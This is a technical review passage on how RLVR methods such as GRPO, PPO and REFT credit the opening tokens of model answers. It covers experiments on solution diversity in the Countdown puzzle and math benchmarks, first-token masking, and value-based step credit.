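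Ji and colleagues trained models on the openings of answers without checking any answers. For each problem, they sampled the first 8 to 128 tokens of one answer, depending on the model, and trained the model to imitate them. They also included a small share of full answers to preserve the model's usual format. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy from 51.4 to 52.6 percent. Training on full solutions that had been checked for correctness also gave 52.6 percent. One extra problem solved on AIME 2024 accounts for well over half of the gain, so the gain is weak evidence that the training helped.

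When they added the check back, keeping only openings from answers that had turned out right, average accuracy rose by another 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 points on the three models. This result is more useful for judging credit because it shows that selecting for right answers added almost nothing to the benefit of training on openings, as we would expect if the openings of right and wrong answers are nearly the same.

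### When the first tokens are most of the outcome

Refusals of harmful requests are the opposite case. Developers often train models to refuse using example refusals or pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why this training mainly changes the first few tokens. Even before safety training, a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue refusing, so it already gives the later tokens of the refusal a high probability. The softmax gradient shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1, so most of the update falls on the tokens that start the refusal.

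In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probability of the next word in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high. The proof assumes that this probability comes close to 1, but the measured averages are well below that, so learning is more concentrated at the start but not confined to it.

The first few words of a response usually show whether the model is refusing, so a training signal about refusal should apply mostly to those words. But when a mathematical answer opens with "To", that word is almost no help in predicting whether the answer will be right.

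In short factual answers, as in refusals, the first token is already part of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. On English questions with answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 models. A random first token lowered accuracy, and in a check on Llama-3.1, a generic phrase for introducing an answer made no difference. The correct first token helps because it contains information about the answer, which the openings "To" and "Let" do not.

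### How to test an opening

A causal test fixes an opening, samples many continuations from the current policy, and compares their success rate with that of other openings to the same prompt. The continuations must be free to differ from the first new token onwards. Liu and colleagues replaced a word but kept the next 49 tokens, which measures only the word's direct influence. Credit should also include the effect the word has by changing those tokens.

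Ordinary rollouts provide a fair comparison within one prompt because the sampler picks the first token at random, but they rarely provide enough data. A token with probability 0.000013 would appear about once in 77,000 rollouts. Pooling rollouts from different prompts biases the comparison, because a model may use "Okay" more often on problems it is more likely to get wrong. Forcing each opening equally often on every prompt avoids both difficulties.

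The test should use the same temperature and length limit as training. Liu and colleagues counted reasoning as wrong if it was unfinished after 8,192 tokens, which penalises openings that lead to long answers. The test should also be repeated during training, because an opening's value changes as the policy changes.

On a single prompt with success rates near 87 percent, detecting a five-point gap between two openings takes about 360 continuations from each. With 32 from each, the measured gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so two equally good openings would often appear to differ. A study of many prompts can allow for this by subtracting the variance expected from sampling. If the measured gaps had a standard deviation of 11 points across prompts, the true gaps would have a standard deviation of about 7. A spread that large would mean that the better opening depends on the problem,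 even if the openings had the same average accuracy.

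## Does training narrow the openings a model will try?

Training narrowed the openings models tried in most of the runs that researchers have measured. The clearest evidence comes from an arithmetic puzzle. After training, two models started their solutions in fewer ways, although they could still complete many of the solutions they no longer started. Some training pipelines narrow openings much less. Narrowing doesn't prove over-crediting, because a model can lose openings even when each one is credited correctly.

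### The first word

Kim and No measured a steady rise in the probability of the most likely first token during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K.

Clipping probably didn't cause the rise. In a similar run on a 3-billion-parameter model, fewer than one token in 10,000 fell outside the clipping range. Answers were about 250 tokens long, so even if every clipped token was a first token, at most about 2 percent of first tokens were clipped. Formatting may have contributed, because the reward included a bonus for correct format, worth a tenth as much as a correct answer. An opener that led to well-formatted answers would have deserved some extra credit.

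We also can't tell from the rise whether the model lost any solutions, since it can reach many solutions after "To". Measuring that loss requires a task where we know all the solutions.

### A puzzle whose solutions can all be listed

Zhou and Li used Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Each number must be used exactly once, and the player can add, subtract, multiply, divide and use parentheses. The possible combinations are few enough that a program can try them all and list every valid solution. Zhou and Li counted two solutions as the same if they differed only in the order of a sum or product. A second program, written independently, produced the same list for all 500 problems they checked.

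They then grouped the solutions into families by first number and first operator. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 belong to the family "4 ×", while (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 belongs to "9 −". The 150 test problems averaged about two and a half families each.

The chance of solving a problem through family $b$ is the product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{solve via } b \mid x) = \pi(b \mid x)\,\pi(\text{valid completion} \mid x, b)$$

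The first probability is the chance that the model starts a solution from the family, and the second is the chance that it completes a valid one after starting. A solution can disappear from the model's samples if either probability falls. The second is close to what earlier sections called an opening's value, but it counts only solutions within the chosen family.

These openings contain more information than "To" or "Let" because a first number and operator rule out some solutions. The study therefore tests the first substantive choice rather than the first word.

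### More correct answers, fewer different ones

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and evaluated public checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their PPO run used $\lambda = 1$, so the first token's credit included the full final reward, as in GRPO. They sampled 320 answers per problem and measured solution coverage, the share of a problem's listed solutions that appeared at least once.

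| Checkpoint | Correct per attempt | At least one of 64 correct | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, the average number of correct answers per problem rose from about 16 to 91 out of 320, but those answers covered only a third as many of the possible solutions at the end of that period as at the start. Coverage had first risen to a peak as the model learned to write answers in the required format, which it rarely did before training. After step 150, accuracy fell along with coverage.

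The evaluation may exaggerate the loss in the PPO run. At step 275, only 29.0 percent of samples contained a readable answer, and nearly all of those answers were right. Training had allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, but the evaluation allowed only 256, so the model may often have reached the limit before finishing. On 33 problems it had solved at step 50, it produced no readable answer at all at step 275.

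Two results still suggest that the narrowing is real. Coverage fell from 56.4 to 28.6 percent on the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both steps. Coverage also fell by 43 percent for the GRPO models, even though they had 1,024 tokens and used the right format in at least 90 percent of samples.

The GRPO run also shows that the openings narrowed before solution coverage declined. Between steps 25 and 100, accuracy on a separate set of 300 problems rose from 14.2 to 32.1 percent. The share of families that the model reached fell from 77 to 64 percent, while solution coverage rose slightly, from 35.8 to 38.5 percent. Coverage declined only after step 100.

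Zhou and Li identify a family from the final answer, but the model may write that answer after trying and rejecting other calculations. They therefore repeated the measurement for the GRPO run using the reasoning text. The variety of openings there fell even further, from the equivalent of about nine equally common choices to about one.

### Starting a solution and completing it

To locate the change, Zhou and Li wrote out valid solutions and measured the probability each model assigned them early and late in training. A fall of one nat in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7. In the PPO run, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token in the text up to the first operation and by 0.28 in the rest, so the opening fell 16 times as much. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of 11.

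The ratio of 16 is per token. The ratio of total losses is smaller because the opening is much shorter than the rest of the solution. In the PPO run, the total loss was 8.5 nats at the opening and 3.1 nats after it, so most of the change was still at the opening, but the ratio was less than three.

Some of that change may be in how the model phrased its solutions. The largest fall was on the token that picks the first number. At step 25 of the PPO run, the model already assigned that token a typical probability of only about 1 in 5,400, although there were three or four numbers to choose from. The model evidently did not usually write solutions in the form that Zhou and Li scored, and it may have moved further from that form as well as from those solutions.

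In the next experiment, Zhou and Li avoided this problem by starting the solution for the model with a prefix such as "Let me try: 4 *" and letting it continue. At step 275 of the PPO run, the chance of a valid solution in the chosen family was 1.8 percent without the prefix and 21.2 percent with it. In the GRPO run, the chance was 10.4 percent without the prefix and 18.8 percent with it.

The prefix should raise the completion rate of any model that seldom starts a family, because it makes that first step certain. Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoints is more informative. Given the same prefixes, the PPO model completed 11.3 percent at step 50, so it improved at completing these families during training. Choosing the remaining arithmetic at random would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

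The prefix also had to include the operator to help. In a version of the test run just after the model had failed an attempt, supplying only the first number left the completion rate at 1.5 percent, the same as prompting the model to try again. Supplying a finished first calculation raised it to 21.1 percent.

Some lost families were harder to recover. The PPO model had used 28 families at step 50 but in none of 320 samples at step 275. For these, a prefix led to completion 52.9 percent of the time. For a broader set of 276 unused families on other problems, the rate was 8.7 percent.

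Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, are less hopeful about longer training. They define a strategy as a group of whole answers that training tends to make more or less likely together. They found that different strategies became increasingly hard to elicit by prompting the trained models. Their runs continued until accuracy dropped abruptly, so a model may first stop starting some solutions and only later lose the ability to complete them. Their conclusion could also differ because it concerns whole strategies rather than first operations.

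### Getting the lost solutions back

If the late model can still complete solutions it no longer starts, some of the lost variety should be recoverable without retraining. Zhou and Li tested several ways to recover it on 100 problems, with 64 samples each. The "earlier model" in the table is the PPO model at step 50.

| Change to the PPO model at step 275 | Solution coverage | Correct per attempt |
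|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 12.5% | 28.2% |
| Different first operator forced in the answer | 10.4% | 28.6% |
| Earlier model's predictions mixed into the answer only | 10.5% | 26.9% |
| Earlier model's predictions mixed into the reasoning | 12.4% | 27.7% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| Layers 20–28 averaged with the earlier model's | 15.2% | 30.5% |
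| Half of the samples taken from the earlier model | 21.1% | 16.1% |

Averaging the late layers raised coverage by more than a third with no loss of accuracy. Taking half the samples from the earlier model recovered more solutions but lost much of the accuracy gained in training. Higher temperatures couldn't fully restore variety either. The best coverage in a wider search over sampling settings was 19.4 percent, compared with 33.7 percent at step 50.

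The layer-averaging result shows that the lost variety can be recovered. Zhou and Li also take it as evidence that the variety was lost at the opening, but averaging layers changes the model's predictions at every token, so the result doesn't show where the loss occurred. In the GRPO run, mixing in the earlier model's predictions only within the final answer slightly increased the number of families that the model reached. This fits their account poorly, because a change that late should not have mattered.

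Zhou and Li ran a more direct test that changed only how the solutions began. They divided the attempts evenly among all the families that could lead to a solution, and compared this with ordinary sampling using the same number of tokens. At step 275 of the PPO run, dividing the attempts raised coverage by 7.7 percentage points and the share of problems solved at least once by 14.8 points. At step 50, before the openings had narrowed, it made no clear difference. Both tests relied on the solver to list the workable families. Since the same information made no clear difference at step 50, the later gain probably came from undoing the narrowing.

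### Mathematics problems

Nobody can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in each answer as a proxy for the answer's family. They measured the entropy of these first calculations, which is zero if every answer starts with the same one and rises as answers spread more evenly over more of them. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. OLMo-3 is an open model trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, then RLVR.

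| Model | Correct per attempt | At least one of 64 correct | First-calculation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 37.7% | 77.4% | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after RLVR | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
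| OLMo-3 7B, after RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

Entropy fell by 30 percent in the smaller Qwen model and 41 percent in the larger one. Among correct answers to GSM8K problems, it fell by about 70 percent in both models, so the drop isn't just because the trained models made fewer wrong starts.

The narrowing barely reduced the chance of finding a correct answer within 64 attempts. On 200 GSM8K problems with 256 attempts each, the 7-billion-parameter model tried about nine different first calculations per problem before training and about two after, while the share of problems solved at least once fell only from 100 to 97.5 percent. The loss of variety matters more to someone who wants different solutions than to someone who wants one correct answer.

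After RLVR, the model stopped working backwards on a word problem about cookies. Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 more than he meant to, dropped 5, and now has 110. The problem asks how many he baked last year. The base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. None of the trained model's 64 answers did so, and 53 set up an equation for last year's number.

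In the full examples that Zhou and Li reproduce, the base model's backward solution and the trained model's equation both begin with "To", so measuring only first tokens would not have shown the difference between them.

The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, also found that RLVR changes next-token probabilities most, on average, near the start of an answer. They compared 32-billion-parameter models before and after training. The probabilities hardly changed at more than 80 percent of positions, and the average change decreased through the middle of the answer and rose a little at the end. But supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, also produced larger changes near the start, so this pattern is not specific to training with rewards, let alone to over-crediting.

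### Training pipelines that narrow less

In OLMo-3, RLVR lowered first-calculation entropy by only about 10 percent while raising accuracy by more than 10 points. Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning before RLVR. Its accuracy rose by 6.5 points on GSM8K, where its entropy rose slightly, and by 9.9 points on MATH-500, where its entropy fell slightly.

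The comparison with OLMo-3 starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show what that stage removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, starting with the base model. It sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason at length, fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the version trained to answer directly, the three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 points.

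Karouzos and colleagues also found that versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 percent of its diversity on average. Two differences could help explain why the Qwen models lost much more. The 15 tasks included summarization and creative writing, which rewarding correct mathematics may not change much. The training also did little to improve accuracy on GSM8K, which was 56 percent for the base model and between 49 and 61 percent afterward, so any narrowing that comes with improvement would probably be small.

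On GSM8K, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity in the version trained to answer directly. The effect of RLVR on diversity therefore depends on the task and on how much diversity earlier training has left.

The training objective also affects how many different solutions a model finds. Zhou and Li used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct up to four different solutions to each Countdown problem, chosen to cover different families. The model covered 70.9 percent of the solutions, compared with 26.8 percent for the late GRPO model. It answered correctly on 33.3 percent of attempts, compared with 42.9 percent for the GRPO model, but found at least one correct answer in 64 attempts on 85.5 percent of problems, compared with 57.0 percent. Teaching only one solution per problem gave 47.1 percent coverage and 12.0 percent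 accuracy.

Later RLVR may remove that variety. When Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model with GRPO for another 500 steps, the entropy of its next-token choices fell to 0.085 nats, so most of those choices were nearly certain. They did not report the model's solution coverage afterward.

The form of the penalty for drifting from the starting model can also affect how varied a model's solutions are. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the usual form led to a single style of solution, while a form that penalizes the model for no longer giving answers the starting model would have given led to several.

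### Is the narrowing a sign of over-crediting?

The Countdown results fit accurate credit at least as well as over-credit, because Zhou and Li's measurements suggest that the favoured families were better for the model. They attribute 65.5 percent of the PPO model's improvement between steps 50 and 275 to better completion, and the other 34.5 percent to the net effect of starting more promising families.

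The rarely used families were also less successful at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the openings, the PPO model completed 21.6 percent of those it used less than 5 percent of the time on its own, compared with 31.3 percent of the others. In the GRPO run, supplying an opening lowered the chance of any valid solution from 43.4 to 35.4 percent. The unfamiliar prompt probably caused part of that drop, because the model also used the required format less often.

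These success rates come from the end of training, when the model had practised the common families far more than the rare ones, so practice may have caused the difference between them. To tell whether the original credit was accurate, we would need each family's success rate at the time its probability began to change.

Random drift is also possible. The PPO run sampled one answer per problem at each step, so it had no group of answers in which to compare openings directly. Zhou and Li also ran each algorithm only once. Repeated runs would help distinguish real differences in value from chance, since chance would tend to make different families dominant each time.

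Li and colleagues found such drift in simulations and tried to counter it in real training. They stored varied correct answers from the starting model and trained again on those that had become less likely. With this method, a 0.5-billion-parameter model had a 46.9 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight attempts, compared with 45.4 percent with GRPO. Accuracy per attempt was almost the same. Most of the gain came from three extra problems on a 40-problem benchmark, so it is weak evidence that drift had made the model lose useful solutions.

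## Does it help to withhold the first token's credit, or to try more openings?

Withholding the first token's credit made almost no difference in the one direct test so far. Trying more openings during training raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points on the larger mathematics benchmarks. Both results come from Kim and No. Other groups do not appear to have repeated either experiment.

### Setting the first token's loss to zero

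Kim and No trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and set the loss on the first token of every rollout to zero, leaving the sampling and the loss on all other tokens unchanged. They also combined this change with REFT, their method for trying more openings. In the table, pass@k is the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer among k samples.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO with mask | REFT | REFT with mask |
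|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 84.53 | 84.61 | 86.28 | 85.75 |
| pass@8 | 95.38 | 95.75 | 96.13 | 95.98 |
| pass@64 | 98.64 | 98.64 | 99.39 | 99.01 |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so the rise from 84.53 to 84.61 amounts to solving one extra problem. When Kim and No repeated ordinary GRPO with three random seeds, pass@1 had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, so a change this small could easily be chance.

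Masking the first token's credit didn't change pass@64, which suggests that direct credit to that token isn't the main thing limiting GRPO. If it were, removing it should have helped most at pass@64, because a model that always starts the same way gains less from extra attempts. The mask also removes any credit the first token deserves, and losing that did no visible harm. This fits the earlier finding that the same model's accuracy on GSM8K drops only about five points when it starts with its twentieth most likely first token instead of its most likely one.

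Over-crediting could still do harm that this test would miss. The mask stops the first token's own update, but all tokens share the model's parameters, so updates on later tokens can still change how the model starts, as Kim and No acknowledge. Words like "To" and "Let" also begin later sentences, where they keep their full credit, and Cheng and colleagues found that updates on one occurrence of a token tend to move other uncertain occurrences of it. They measured this with plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimiser, hides differences in size between tokens' updates. Kim and No trained with a version of Adam, so the strength of the effect in their run is unknown.

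They do not report how the probabilities of the openers changed in the masked run. If the range of openers narrowed anyway, the test can't show whether narrowing is harmful.

The mask also covers only one token, so the verb the model chooses after "To", such as "determine" or "find", still receives the rollout's whole advantage. GSM8K leaves little room for improvement. The model solved 98.18 percent of the problems within 64 attempts even before training, and ordinary GRPO left only 18 problems unsolved. A loss of variety that matters on harder problems might not show up on GSM8K.

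### Giving four openings an equal share

REFT, short for Rollout Exploration with First-Token Diversification, changes only how a group of rollouts begins:

1. Take the 20 first tokens that the model considers most likely for this prompt.
2. Draw four of them at random, ignoring their probabilities.
3. Start an equal number of rollouts with each one, which means two each in a group of eight.
4. Let the model continue each rollout as usual, then score the answers and update the model as in ordinary GRPO.

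In one GSM8K problem, Carlos spends $90 to plant a lemon tree. Each year he sells seven lemons at $1.50 each and spends $3 on upkeep. The task is to find how many years pass before he starts earning money. He nets $7.50 a year, so he breaks even in year 12 and starts earning money in year 13. In Kim and No's logs, all eight ordinary rollouts were wrong, and five of them answered 12. Because all eight received the same accuracy score, the model could learn nothing from the group about getting the answer right.

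REFT drew "First", "Carlos", "To" and "When" for this problem, and seven of its eight rollouts were right. Counting accuracy alone, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.378 and the wrong one −2.646. Suppose the failure began with "To":

| First token | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 2 | 0 | +0.76 |
| "Carlos" | 2 | 0 | +0.76 |
| "When" | 2 | 0 | +0.76 |
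| "To" | 1 | 1 | −2.27 |

A single mistake, perhaps hundreds of tokens into the answer, would push "To" down three times as hard as it pushes each of the other openings up. REFT gives the model more openings to compare, but with only two results for each, so it doesn't make the credit in a single group more accurate.

Kim and No chose this example to illustrate the method. More correct answers also do not always give the model more to learn from. In the earlier glasses-of-water example, REFT replaced eight failures with eight successes, so neither group contained both correct and incorrect answers to compare.

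### What happens without an importance correction

Ordinary sampling picks openers in proportion to their probability. Under REFT, each of the 20 candidates begins one rollout in 20 on average, whatever its probability. The standard adjustment is an importance correction, which multiplies each rollout's contribution by the ratio of the policy's probability for the opener to the sampler's.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the correction would multiply the weight of rollouts with the most likely opener by about 0.653 / 0.05 = 13, and of those with the twentieth most likely by 0.000013 / 0.05 = 0.00026. The model would again learn almost entirely from its usual opener. Kim and No therefore omit the correction, and acknowledge that this makes the update a biased estimate of the ordinary one.

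We can work out what this does to the first token. In ordinary GRPO, the expected push on an opener's score is proportional to $\pi(f \mid x)(V(f) - V(x))$. Under REFT, for answers of equal length and before dividing by the standard deviation, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{20}\big(V(f) - \bar V\big)$$

where $\bar V$ is the plain average of the 20 candidates' success rates. The opener's own probability has dropped out. A rare opener that beats the average now gets as large a push as a common one, and two equally good openers still get the same push on average.

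The usual opener's probability also rises more slowly under REFT. In the 7-billion-parameter model, answers that start with this opener succeed 87.7 percent of the time. If all the other candidates match the twentieth, at 85.4 percent, the usual opener's expected push falls from 0.0052 under GRPO to 0.0011 under REFT, about a fifth as much. This fits Kim and No's measurements, in which the top opener's probability stayed comparatively stable under REFT.

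But REFT is unlikely to make rare openers common. The most likely opener starts out 50,000 times as probable as the twentieth, and small updates would take a very long time to close that gap. REFT may affect the later tokens more, because the model is trained equally on continuations of all 20 openers, even though it will rarely use most of them when it answers on its own.

Some methods mask tokens that the model did not choose, so that the update ignores them. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) restarts training rollouts from saved prefixes and masks those prefixes so that they don't get credit for the new continuation. By the same reasoning, REFT should mask the first tokens it forces, but Kim and No's masked version scored 0.53 points lower than plain REFT, a difference that may be chance. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), which inserts steering tokens into rollouts, reached 63.8 percent accuracy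 on MATH when it masked the steering positions and 65.6 percent when it didn't. The mask also gave the remaining tokens more weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting the steering tokens.

### How much REFT helps

REFT's largest reported gain over GRPO in mathematics comes partly from how the benchmarks were averaged. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 37.58 percent with GRPO to 43.82 percent with REFT. That average gives equal weight to MATH-500, with 500 problems, AMC 2023, with 40, and two AIME competitions, with 30 each. One AIME problem changes its benchmark's score by 3.33 points, and Kim and No sampled only one answer per problem for this score. Across all 600 problems, the GRPO model solved 389 and the REFT model 405, a rise from 64.8 to 67.5 percent.

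Kim and No repeated the comparison with three training seeds for each of three models. These are the mean accuracies, in percent, for GRPO and then REFT:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain in four-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.7 → 61.1 | 8.9 → 15.6 | 4.4 → 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.5 → 36.8 | 5.6 → 6.7 | 2.2 → 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3 → 73.1 | 14.4 → 21.1 | 12.2 → 16.7 | 5.1 |

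The direction is consistent, so the gain is probably real. It is 0.8 to 1.4 points on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the two Qwen models gained 1.7 and 0.9 points, with standard deviations of about 0.3. The average gains are much larger, mostly because of the small competition benchmarks.

REFT also improved pass@64, which narrowing should lower the most. On the four harder benchmarks, the gain averaged 3.1 points across three models, each trained with both GRPO and DAPO.

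In programming, REFT beat GRPO in all twelve comparisons (two models, three benchmarks, and both pass@1 and pass@8). Its pass@1 was 0.6 to 3.2 points higher. One of the two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, writes code immediately, so its first token is already part of the program and its results are weaker evidence about empty openers like "To". The current version of the work tests eight models, up from four in *Where Rollouts Begin*, Kim and No's earlier version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

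### Does it have to be the first token?

Kim and No compared REFT with other ways of making rollouts more varied, again using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K.

| Change to ordinary GRPO | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.53 | 98.64 |
| REFT | 86.28 | 99.39 |
| REFT's scheme at the second token | 85.29 | 98.48 |
| REFT's scheme at the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens | 85.37 | 97.95 |
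| Temperature of 2.0 at the first token | 85.59 | 98.56 |
| Different temperatures for different rollouts | 85.06 | 98.33 |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 85.67 | 97.95 |
| Branching at uncertain tokens | 84.61 | 97.73 |

Raising the temperature at the first token is the closest alternative to REFT, but it spreads the rollouts much less widely. At a temperature of 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would use its twentieth opener in only about 1.4 percent of groups of eight rollouts, while REFT includes it in 20 percent.

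REFT did best at both sample sizes, and only REFT beat ordinary GRPO at pass@64. Given the seed-to-seed variation Kim and No measured, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so REFT's 0.6-point lead over raising the temperature at uncertain tokens could be chance. Its 1.0-point lead over the second-token version is less likely to be chance, but one run of each is weak evidence that the first position is special.

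Varying the number of openers per group gave a clearer result:

| Openers in a group of eight | Rollouts per opener | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 84.23 |
| 2 | 4 | 85.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 86.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 85.82 |

With one opener per group, the model still trains on many different openers over the whole run, but training never compares them on the same problem. That version did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the benefit seems to depend on having several openers in the same group.

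Most of the gain from comparing openers seems to come from what the model learns in the rest of the answer. With the first token masked in both methods, REFT still beat GRPO by 1.14 points, about two thirds of its advantage without the mask. Better credit for the first token could therefore explain only part of the gain.

Kim and No suggest that more varied groups are more likely to contain a correct answer. As training went on, groups with no correct answer became less common under REFT than under ordinary sampling. However, a better model produces fewer such groups with either sampling method, which weakens this evidence. In some of these comparisons, the share of groups with identical rewards was also similar under both methods, so REFT had mostly replaced groups of eight wrong answers with groups of eight correct ones, which provide no contrast either.

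### Rewarding different first tokens

In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed the reward instead of the sampling. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to explore two lines of reasoning within one answer and then combine them. In two of every ten training steps, the model received a small bonus if the two lines began with different tokens.

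The one-token bonus raised the average of seven accuracy scores from 49.3 to 51.3 percent. Bonuses based on the first two to four tokens gave averages between 49.5 and 51.2. Almost half of the gain from the one-token bonus came from a single score, pass@16 on AIME 2024, which rose from 37.1 to 43.3 percent. Elsewhere, Qian and colleagues report 40.2 percent instead of 43.3 for the same setting. With the lower figure, the one-token bonus would average 50.8, below two of the longer bonuses.

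The experiment supports the idea that different starts can help, but it doesn't replicate REFT. The rewarded token begins a line of reasoning partway through an answer, and the bonus changes the training objective. Qian and colleagues also point out that two lines of reasoning can begin differently and still use the same strategy.

### When the opening provides most of the gain

The masking result may not carry over to base models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found two-token openings that raise these models' accuracy without any training. Starting the answer with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, and starting it with "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B's from 72 to 87 percent.

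They then trained both models with GRPO, both in ordinary runs, where the models chose their own openings, and in runs where every rollout began with the supplied opening, which was excluded from the loss. The runs with a supplied opening started at an accuracy that ordinary training took about 100 steps to reach with Olmo and about 50 with Qwen, and further training added little.

Ordinary GRPO learned to produce the same openings, raising their probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The rise was justified, because an opening that succeeds 78 percent of the time in a model that averages 42 percent should get a credit of +0.36. By comparison, the earlier estimate for the usual opener in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about +0.008.

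Wang and colleagues also swapped openings between the base and trained versions of Olmo. In this experiment, the opening ran to two tokens past the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

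Nearly all of the improvement came from the opening, so withholding the opening's credit in ordinary training could keep this model from learning what helped it most.

In another experiment, the opening accounted for less of the gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) forced a base model to begin with "Alright", the word its trained version always began with, and recovered about 35 percent of the improvement from training. The total rose to 90.5 percent when it also substituted the trained model's choices at later points where the two models would have chosen differently.

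An opening's effect on accuracy seems to come from what followed it in the training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of Olmo's training data and retrained the model. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the original text.

The effect also varies a great deal between models. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B. Among models with further training, starting with "Okay" raised the score of the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B by only 1.6 points. It raised the scores of two Qwen3 models by 6 to 7 points with their thinking mode off, but also roughly doubled the length of their answers. With thinking on, it made no difference.

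## How can credit be divided at the points where an answer could have gone another way?

We can credit each step of an answer by how much it changes the chance that the final answer is correct. To estimate that chance after a step, we stop the answer there, let the model finish it several times, and take the fraction that are correct. A neutral opener such as "To" then gets almost no credit, while the step that sets up the right equation gets a lot. Methods that work this way have usually beaten GRPO, but they take more computation, and there is little evidence that their gains come from better credit for the opening.

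### Credit as a change in value

A step's credit is the value of the prefix after it minus the value of the prefix before it:

$$A(\text{step}) = V(\text{prefix after the step}) - V(\text{prefix before the step})$$

Take a problem that the model solves 60 percent of the time, and a correct answer with five steps:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit | Broadcast credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
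| Opener | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 | +0.40 |
| Setting up the equation | 0.61 | 0.85 | +0.24 | +0.40 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| Correcting the slip | 0.55 | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Final answer | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.40 |

The five credits sum to 0.40, because the values between the first and the last cancel. Broadcast credit, with the prompt's value as the baseline, gives the full 0.40 to every step, so it over-credits the opener by 0.39 and rewards the slip. If the model had missed the slip and answered wrongly, the final step would get −0.55 and the sum would be −0.60. Broadcast credit would then penalize the good setup by 0.60.

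The two kinds of credit lead to the same update on average. Broadcast credit for a step equals the step's own credit plus the credits of all the other steps. The later credits average to zero over the possible continuations, and the earlier ones act as a baseline, so dividing the credit removes only noise.

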